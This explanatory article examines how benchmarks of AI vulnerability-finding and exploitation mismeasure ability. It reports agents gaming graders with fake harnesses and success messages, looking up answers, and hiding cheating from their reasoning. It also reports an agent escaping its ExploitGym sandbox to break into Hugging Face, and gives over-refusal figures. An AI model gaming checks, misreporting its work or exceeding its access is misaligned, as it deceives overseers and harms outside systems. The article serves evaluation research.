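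Of 338 runs, 116 passed the run-time checks, but 51 of those (44%) had not run the vulnerable code. The other 65, which appear to be genuine successes, covered 12 of the 20 vulnerabilities.

The false successes also changed the ranking by putting the worst model first. In the simpler of two set-ups, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, passed the run-time checks on 18 of the 20 vulnerabilities, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 each passed on 17. After the comparison with the flaw's location, GPT-5 had nine successes, Sonnet 4 had eight and gpt-oss-20b had five.

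Some of the false programs contained their own copy of the flawed logic and attacked that instead of the project. Others wrote the expected result directly, or printed the success message whatever happened. One created the expected file by using the library as intended.

In the other set-up, the agents received possible routes through the code from static analysis, and a run counted only if the agent reached the end of the route. The share of successes that were false fell from 58% to 33%, but the share of runs that passed also fell, from 87% to 23%. Because the prompt and the check changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

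Even the figure of 65 may be too high. The last comparison shows only that the program reached the vulnerable code. The team still relied on the agent's own success message as evidence that it triggered the flaw. Magma and CyberGym are less exposed to this kind of error because an agent there normally submits a data file, which can't contain a copy of the vulnerable program. The risk returns when an agent writes its own harness, as PBFuzz did for OpenSSL.

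A real crash can still come from the wrong bug. Whether it counts depends on the check.

| Check | A different bug can pass if | The right bug can fail if |
|---|---|---|
| Success message or side effect | it produces the same effect | the effect doesn't appear |
| Any sanitizer crash | it causes any crash | the sanitizer can't detect it |
| Crash before the fix but not after | the later build fixes that bug too, or rejects the file earlier | the fix is incomplete, or the file also triggers a bug that remains |
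| Magma's canary | the canary contains a mistake | the input triggers another listed bug first |

Ding and Wu measured how much this matters on CyberGym. They defined the target as the flaw behind the crash report that OSS-Fuzz's original input produced. GLM-5.3, running in Claude Code with one attempt of up to four hours per task, passed CyberGym's two-build check on 1,286 tasks (85.3%). That is slightly above Claude Mythos 5's published 83.8%, although the set-ups differed.

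For each pass, they compared the crash type and the last three project functions in the call chain with those in the original report. If these matched, they counted the pass as a hit. If not, a language model examined the source code and judged whether both crashes had the same cause. By this method, 89 passes came from a different bug, and another ten had too little evidence to judge. Without those 99, the score falls to 78.8%.

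In HarfBuzz, a text layout library, for example, the target bug was in the code for one kind of font data, but GLM-5.3's input crashed the code for another kind. The input passed because the later build also included a separate fix for that second bug.

The check also rejected some inputs that had triggered the intended bug, and counting them offsets part of the drop. GLM-5.3 produced 149 inputs that failed because they crashed both builds. By Ding and Wu's method, 20 of these had triggered the intended bug in the older build. In total, the model triggered the intended bug in 80.1% of tasks, about five points below its normal score.

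Errors in the task materials may explain many of the wrong hits. Ding and Wu also audited the materials for every task and judged 338 of them, or 22.4%, to be inconsistent. In 205 tasks, the supposedly fixed build still contained a flaw that fitted the description. In 110, the description and the patch both concerned a different bug from the one in the crash report. An agent that triggers the bug described in such a task has followed its instructions. Of GLM-5.3's passes on those 110 tasks, 40% hit a bug other than the target, compared with 3.7% on tasks with no known inconsistency. Wang and colleagues had checked whether a sample of descriptions was informative enough, but that check could miss an informative description of the wrong bug.

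Language models made most of the judgements in the audit, and no person independently checked the verdicts on which bug each input hit. Reviewers did recheck 90 of the task labels without seeing the original answers, and they changed two. The audit is also limited to one run of one model. Still, if inputs that trigger the wrong bug can add several points to a score, a lead of one or two points near the top of CyberGym is very weak evidence of greater ability.

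Adding canaries would prevent much of this overcounting, but someone would have to write one for each of the 1,507 bugs. Comparing causes after the run takes less work but is less reliable. Neither method works for a bug that nobody has found yet, so people have to judge those successes by hand.

### How much the prompt gives away

Giving a model a vulnerability's description, location or patch changes the task from finding the vulnerability to reproducing it. Reproduction is useful, but a high score on it is easily mistaken for skill at finding vulnerabilities. The table lists common kinds of help, from least to most.

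| Help beyond the source code | Situation it resembles | What the tool still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| None (CyberGym level 0) | A search for unknown bugs | Find a bug and trigger it |
| A written description (level 1) | A CVE record without a triggering input | Locate the bug and trigger it |
| The chain of calls at the crash (level 2) | A detailed bug report | Work out the cause and trigger it |
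| The patch (level 3) | A published fix that some users have not installed | Work back from the fix to an input |
| The trigger condition (PBFuzz) | A finished analysis by an expert | Write an input that meets the condition |

GPT-4.1 scored nearly five times as high at level 3 as at level 0, so a score is hard to interpret without its level. At level 0, it triggered five of the 142 bugs that were newer than its training data. This 3.5% rate is the same as its rate on all the bugs, so there is no sign that memorizing bugs from its training data helped it at this level, though five successes are very few to judge from.

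Level 0 isn't an accurate measure of discovery either. The agent starts with the information that the code contains a bug that an input to the supplied program can trigger, which makes the task easier than auditing new software, where a person doesn't know this. But the check is designed to count only the target bug, so an agent that finds a different real flaw may get no credit, as Shi and colleagues complain.

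Help also raises scores on other kinds of vulnerability. *AXE* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on CVE-Bench, a set of 40 serious web application flaws that the agent has to exploit. Earlier tools that could only interact with the running application succeeded on 10%. A single agent that also had the source code, the type of weakness and its location succeeded on 17.5%, and a team of specialised agents with the same information reached 30%.

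These results correspond to four, seven and 12 flaws. The difference between four and seven could be luck, and the single agent differed from the earlier tools in its design as well as in the information it had. The locations were also unusually good hints, because people had worked them out from patches and public exploits. An automatic scanner would often point to the wrong place.

### Agents that look for the answer

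An agent with a command line can search for a solution instead of working one out. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, published *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, an audit of the centre's past evaluations. It distinguishes two forms of cheating. In solution contamination, the agent obtains information that reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it gets credit by exploiting a gap in the automatic scoring.

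Models cheated successfully in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. GPT-5 found answers online three times and o3 did so once. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, models cheated successfully in at least 4.8% of runs. In some of its tasks, the agent was supposed to use a particular vulnerability to make a server stop responding, but it flooded the server with data instead. Several models found shortcuts in the same few tasks, which suggests that fixing those tasks would remove much of the problem.

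Using only new bugs doesn't prevent an agent from looking up answers. CAISI notes that an agent can find a solution online even if someone published it after the model's training ended. The answer may also be in the test environment. In one Cybench puzzle, agents could read a configuration file that contained the solution.

A score can be too high if the agent looks up the answers, which are often online for benchmarks of known vulnerabilities. Ding and Wu disabled GLM-5.3's web-search and web-reading tools. In CAISI's logs, however, agents reached online solutions through ordinary command-line and Python tools, so evaluators need to restrict the network connection itself. That can interfere with legitimate work, such as installing software the agent needs.

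Attempts to cheat are much more common than successes. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five models tested sometimes broke the rules of its cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates count attempts, so scores were not necessarily too high by the same amount. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat, but NIST, CAISI's parent agency, cites an earlier experiment with deliberately impossible tasks in which more capable models generally cheated more.

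*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR (2026) and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's evaluation agents and found that agents had worked to make *ExploitGym*'s scorer accept false solutions.

The main defence against cheating is to read the transcripts, which record what each agent did. There are too many for people to read in full, so CAISI uses other language models to search them. In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), several reviewer models receive the transcript, the intended solution and a list of known tricks. Each rates its confidence that the agent cheated from 1 to 10, and the system reports cases that average at least 5. People then confirmed each successful case in the published results. The method can still miss cheating, so CAISI calls its cheating rates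 lower bounds.

Asking the model whether it cheated is less reliable. In AISI's tests, models did not consistently admit to what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left it out too. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of the actions that AISI classified as cheating. A reviewer therefore has to check the commands an agent ran. This would show whether the agent downloaded an answer, but not whether the model remembered one from training.

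### Refusals

Safety training can instead make a score too low, because evaluators such as Vals AI count a refusal as a failure. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in which people defended computer systems. The models refused 12.2% of requests overall, with individual models ranging from 6.6% to 19.5%. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of similar requests without them.

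If a model could trigger 80% of a benchmark's bugs but refused 12.2% of the tasks at random, it would score about 70%. That loss is larger than the gain GLM-5.3 got from triggering the wrong bugs. The loss also differs between models, so refusals can change their ranking.

An apparent refusal can be a technical failure. An early draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet a refusal rate of 42%. The team then checked the logs and found that all 91 cases were capacity failures in Anthropic's service. None of the four models had refused in 400 runs, all of which presented the task as authorised testing. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a review of 6,390 transcripts, lists refusals and faulty tools among the problems evaluators should look for.

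Developers and some government testers can switch off a model's safeguards, which gives a better measure of what it can do. The public version's score is still the right one for a customer who wants to know how much the product will help. Evaluators who can test only the public version can at least count refusals, service failures and unsuccessful attempts separately.

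## What real software and simulated networks add

Magma and CyberGym measure the ability to trigger known bugs, which is only one part of an attack. A benchmark score is a useful warning sign if this ability predicts skill at the other parts; otherwise, those parts need separate tests.

### Big Sleep's SQLite bug

In October 2024, Big Sleep, the successor to Naptime, found a previously unknown memory-safety bug in SQLite, a database engine and one of Magma's nine libraries. Google Project Zero, which built the agent with Google DeepMind, believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable bug of this kind in widely used software. SQLite's developers fixed the bug the day they received the report, before the faulty code appeared in an official release.

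The team gave the agent recent changes to SQLite's code, with the developers' notes, and asked it to look for related problems that remained. Human researchers often work this way because programmers tend to repeat their mistakes. The agent, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, began with a vague theory about one change, wrote a test for it and triggered a slightly different bug. It explained the fault properly only after the program had crashed. The same run might have failed a benchmark that required triggering one particular bug.

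The crash came from a debugging check in the test build. The team judged from the code that the bug was probably exploitable in a release build, but the agent did not write an exploit.

The team also asked why fuzzers had missed the bug. OSS-Fuzz could not have found it, because its harness left out the part of SQLite that contained the bug, and another available harness used an older version of the code. The team then ran the fuzzer AFL on the same program as the agent, and it did not trigger the bug in 150 processor-hours. This censored run shows only that AFL needed more time. AFL also lacked the agent's hint, and it is poorly suited to a text format like SQL, where most random changes produce an invalid query.

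The team thought at the time that a fuzzer written specially for its target would probably be at least as good as the agent at finding vulnerabilities. Seven months later, Heelan found his kernel bug without an agent, so the SQLite result is also only weak evidence that finding unknown bugs requires one.

### Larger searches

AFuzz, a system from May 2026, also starts from old bugs. An agent works out the cause of a past bug, suggests other places in the program that may share it, and writes and runs test code for each suggestion. AFuzz targets logic bugs, which give a fuzzer little feedback to follow. In about a month on V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, it produced 40 bug reports, three of them duplicates. Starting from the same V8 bugs, it produced another 19 reports, one of them a duplicate, for the engines used by Firefox and Safari.

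The V8 reports earned $35,000 in bounties and two CVEs. The payments are good evidence that outsiders accepted at least some of the bugs. But the 37 distinct bugs led to only two CVEs, which suggests that many were not serious vulnerabilities, unless more CVEs were still to come.

*FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines several agents with conventional fuzzing. One agent marks suspicious places in the code, another checks whether the fault looks real, and a third writes inputs to trigger it, with help from a fuzzer. The system counts a vulnerability only if an input crashes the program at the same place every time with a sanitizer on. Like CyberGym's, this criterion measures triggering rather than exploitation.

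The system found 36 of 40 known C and C++ bugs from the 2025 final of AIxCC, a US government competition for automated bug-finding systems. With so few bugs, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 77% to 96%. The developers may also have known the bugs while they built the system, since the contest was over.

The paper reports 29 new vulnerabilities in 12 projects in its abstract, but 41 in 19 projects in its introduction. Maintainers confirmed and fixed all 29, and two have CVEs. The other 12 may have been found later or may not have received a reply from maintainers, so 29 is the safer figure to quote.

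OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes the largest search, which covered the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. In one run, an automated system validated 948 vulnerabilities that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine, and it wrote a proposed patch for each. The model calls cost $1.2 million.

OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), a Russian-language news report on the study, describes the process. Agents first picked out the 2.8 million lines of code that looked most promising, about 7% of the kernel. Other agents searched those lines for flaws, then removed false alarms by writing trial exploits and running them in isolated virtual machines. The system identified 1,724 flaws. A person then checked every working exploit and patch. Working exploits checked by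 a person are much stronger confirmation than a list of suspicious code, although the check was part of OpenAI's own process.

Reports differ on which model was used. OpenNET names GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber, while Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) names GPT-6 Cyber. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an unreleased model. Until the model is identified, nobody outside OpenAI can compare the result with the same model's benchmark scores.

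### What a count of new bugs can measure

These searches leave little doubt that AI systems can do more than repeat old answers. A model can't have memorised the triggering input for an unknown bug, although it may remember similar bugs. The searches also covered real programs that people had tested for years, and the Linux study gives a price.

The totals are much harder to turn into a measure of skill. A large total may be due as much to the number of bugs in the kernel as to the model, and nobody knows how many there were to find. If the searched part of the kernel had 2,000 vulnerabilities of the kind OpenAI counted, the system found almost half of them, but if it had 20,000, the system found about 5%.

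The Linux study also has no control group, because nobody has spent the same money on fuzzing the same code. At four cents per core-hour, the rough price used earlier for Magma, $1.2 million would buy about 30 million core-hours, or more than 3,400 years on one core. Böhme and Falk's work suggests that the later years would add few bugs, but this is only a prediction. Project Zero did have a small control, an AFL run of 150 hours on one bug. OpenAI does report that stronger models found more vulnerabilities, which suggests that the model mattered as well as the system around it.

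Teams also choose which results to publish. Project Zero's post describes a successful search, and a similar search that found nothing would probably have attracted less attention or gone unpublished. A benchmark reduces this problem because its tasks are fixed in advance and failures count toward the score.

Totals from different teams also can't be added together, because the teams may have found the same bugs. Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, reports that people using AI were finding the same kernel bugs so quickly that secrecy only delayed the fixes. The kernel's developers therefore changed their rules to send AI-found bugs through a public process. If two companies each announce 500 kernel bugs, they could have found well under 1,000 different bugs between them.

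A test on real systems can still count failures. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware, each with a definite security goal. The table shows the share of these challenges that two OpenAI models completed.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

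Astra is well ahead of Sol on the first three levels. Both models attempted the same kinds of task, so this gap is easier to interpret than a difference between two counts of new bugs. The difficulty labels are less convincing, because Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges, and Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones. Either the labels don't match how hard the challenges are for models, or there are too few challenges at each difficulty to tell.

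Irregular also reports that Astra's average success rate on CyScenarioBench, which tests whole attack workflows, was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. Astra also solved 20 of 22 separate, narrower challenges at least once. That score counts a challenge as solved if any of the repeated attempts succeeded, so it is closer to pass@k than to the success rate of a typical run.

### From a crash to an exploit

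ExploitGym starts with an input that already triggers the bug, which is the point where CyberGym stops. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) traces the benchmark to two groups that had independently planned the same kind of test, CyberGym's team at Berkeley and researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy. They began working together after one of CyberGym's authors gave a talk at the institute.

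*ExploitGym* has 898 vulnerabilities. In its original results, Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 (17.5%) and GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13.4%). Mythos Preview had triggered 83.1% of the bugs on CyberGym, where it had to write the triggering input itself. The two benchmarks have different sets of tasks, but the choice of bugs alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

An exploit must put particular bytes in particular places to give the attacker control of the program rather than just crash it. Modern systems make this harder with defences such as placing code and data at random addresses, so an exploit may need a second flaw that reveals those addresses.

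Feedback also probably helps less with exploitation than with triggering, because an exploit that is one byte away from working and one that could never work may both end in a crash.

Some bugs can't be exploited. In the picture viewer, a 17-byte caption triggers the bug by overwriting one unused byte, but if the format limited captions to 17 bytes, an attacker might be unable to exploit it. The highest possible score on a test of exploitation may therefore be well below CyberGym's, and the exploited bugs, 17.5% of the total, could be a larger share of those that can be exploited. The rate also depends on the model and the time limit. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 33.7% with six hours per task.

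The Linux study shows a similar narrowing within one system. Of the 1,724 flaws, 948 (55%) led to exploits that gave full control, 291 led to exploits that leaked information, and at least 485 led to neither. The 55% isn't directly comparable to ExploitGym's rates, because OpenAI's agents chose which bugs to pursue and used trial exploits to decide which flaws were real.

OpenAI tested the exploits on typical Linux systems with common defences switched on. OpenNET reports that only 21 of the 948 full-control exploits (2%) also worked in the hardened environment of kernelCTF, a Google contest for kernel exploits. The defences didn't necessarily stop the rest, because the contest environment also exposes less of the kernel to an ordinary user, so many of the flaws may have been out of reach there. Twenty-one is still a large number for that target, since contestants had demonstrated only 26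 such exploits in all of 2026.

The cost per exploit depends heavily on the target. The full cost was $1.21 million, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 exploits, which OpenNET compares with contest prizes of $20,000 to $70,000 for one exploit of this kind. Dividing the same total by only the 21 exploits that worked on the hardened target gives about $58,000 each, which is within the range of the prizes. That calculation is unfair to OpenAI because its run was not aimed at the contest. But the prizes are for hard targets, so the $1,280 average may make AI look cheaper than it is for such targets. Neither figure includes the cost of building the system or paying people to check its results.

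In two cases, agents attacked the test environment. During the Linux study, one agent's attempts to exploit a kernel flaw kept causing crashes, which it traced to an unknown bug in QEMU, the software that simulated the test computer. An agent at the next stage then wrote an exploit for that bug. The more serious case occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was running models on ExploitGym without safeguards and with limited internet access. Decipher reports that an agent trying to solve the benchmark exploited an unknown flaw in the software that controlled its access to outside packages, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

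The Hugging Face break-in is strong evidence that models of that time could find and exploit unknown flaws in systems in everyday use. Nobody designed it as a test, so it gives no success rate. The agents completed a real attack during an evaluation that scored them on artificial ones, which shows how far a benchmark score can be from what a model can do.

### A simulated company network

A cyber range is a simulated network that security experts build for attack practice. In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and got through 22 steps on average.

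A long attack can fail even if the model is good at every step. If each of 32 steps succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole attack would succeed only 3% of the time (0.90³²). At 97% per step it would succeed 38% of the time, and at 99%, 72%. These figures are not predictions, because real agents can go back and retry, but they show how a fairly small improvement at each step can take a model from almost never completing an attack to usually completing it.

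The AI Security Institute then built harder ranges, and in December 2026 it reported results for the hardest, Zero Energy. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and keeps its office, management and research systems separate. A US security company helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences. Unlike The Last Ones, the range has no planted route for an attacker. The models' goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems, and they received no further guidance.

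| Model | Outcome | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the newer Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The five hours in that headline are presumably its fastest run, since the median was three times as long. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, which is still far above GPT-5.6 Sol's result.

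The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The simulated network's computers had automatic protection, but no security staff or AI system responded to alarms, so the models could work for many hours and set off alarms without anyone trying to stop them. One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent patches. The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users.

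Zorz reports that a misconfigured router in the range also helped the models, by letting them reach protected internal services without first taking over the machines meant to block the way. The result therefore shows that the models could defeat strong internal defences, but not that they could have got through the outer ones. However, AISI thought that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results.

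Triggering scores would have predicted this outcome poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol triggered 71.2% of the bugs in SEC-Bench Pro but failed every attempt at Zero Energy. This is only one model, but there is good reason to expect such gaps, because attacks on company networks often depend on passwords, permissions and trust relationships between computers, which no Magma or CyberGym task tests. A model that can't trigger memory bugs may still be able to use a stolen password.

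### What attackers have used

Most of these tests measure what AI systems can do when researchers direct them. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) examined how often attackers had used the bugs that AI helped to find. He works at VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information and keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited in real attacks.

Garrity counted 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery and found evidence of attacks on 14 of them (1.3%). The list combines Garrity's own record of discoveries from Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme, with data from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

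The 1.3% rate for AI-found bugs is close to Garrity's 1.4% for all vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, so it isn't evidence that AI-found bugs are safer than others. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate for AI-found bugs could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

The two rates also measure slightly different things. The 1.4% is the number of vulnerabilities VulnCheck added to its catalogue in those six months (495) divided by the number of CVEs published in the same period, although many of the 495 had CVEs from earlier periods. The 1.3% is the share of a single group of vulnerabilities that attackers have used so far. A fairer comparison would match each AI-found bug with others of the same age in similar software. Age matters because the median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack was 80 days, so many recent bugs had not had long to appear in the catalogue.

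Whether attackers exploit a vulnerability also depends on the kind of software it is in. A third of the newly catalogued vulnerabilities were in content management systems, which run websites and are easy for attackers to reach. A bug in a picture library can be just as exploitable but attract no attacks because another route is easier. Garrity's rate therefore can't be used to correct ExploitGym's 17.5%, or the reverse, because Garrity's rate measures what attackers chose to do and defenders noticed, while ExploitGym measures what models achieved when asked.

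The list is also selective. It includes bugs that researchers credited to AI and reported, usually so that developers could fix them. A criminal who finds a bug with AI has good reason to keep it secret, and defenders who later discover the attack may never learn that AI was involved.

Garrity also compared Anthropic's claims with public records. Anthropic had reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, but he could trace only 126 to published CVEs, and attackers had exploited one of those. He concluded that the available evidence did not support the hype, though he expected it would be worth checking again as stronger models became widely available. This gap is a good reason not to treat a company's count of findings as a count of confirmed vulnerabilities. Some findings may be false or duplicates, but others may be awaiting a fix, and developers may have fixed some without requesting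 a CVE.

His data run to the end of June 2026, so they predate the Hugging Face break-in, both Astra models and OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel.
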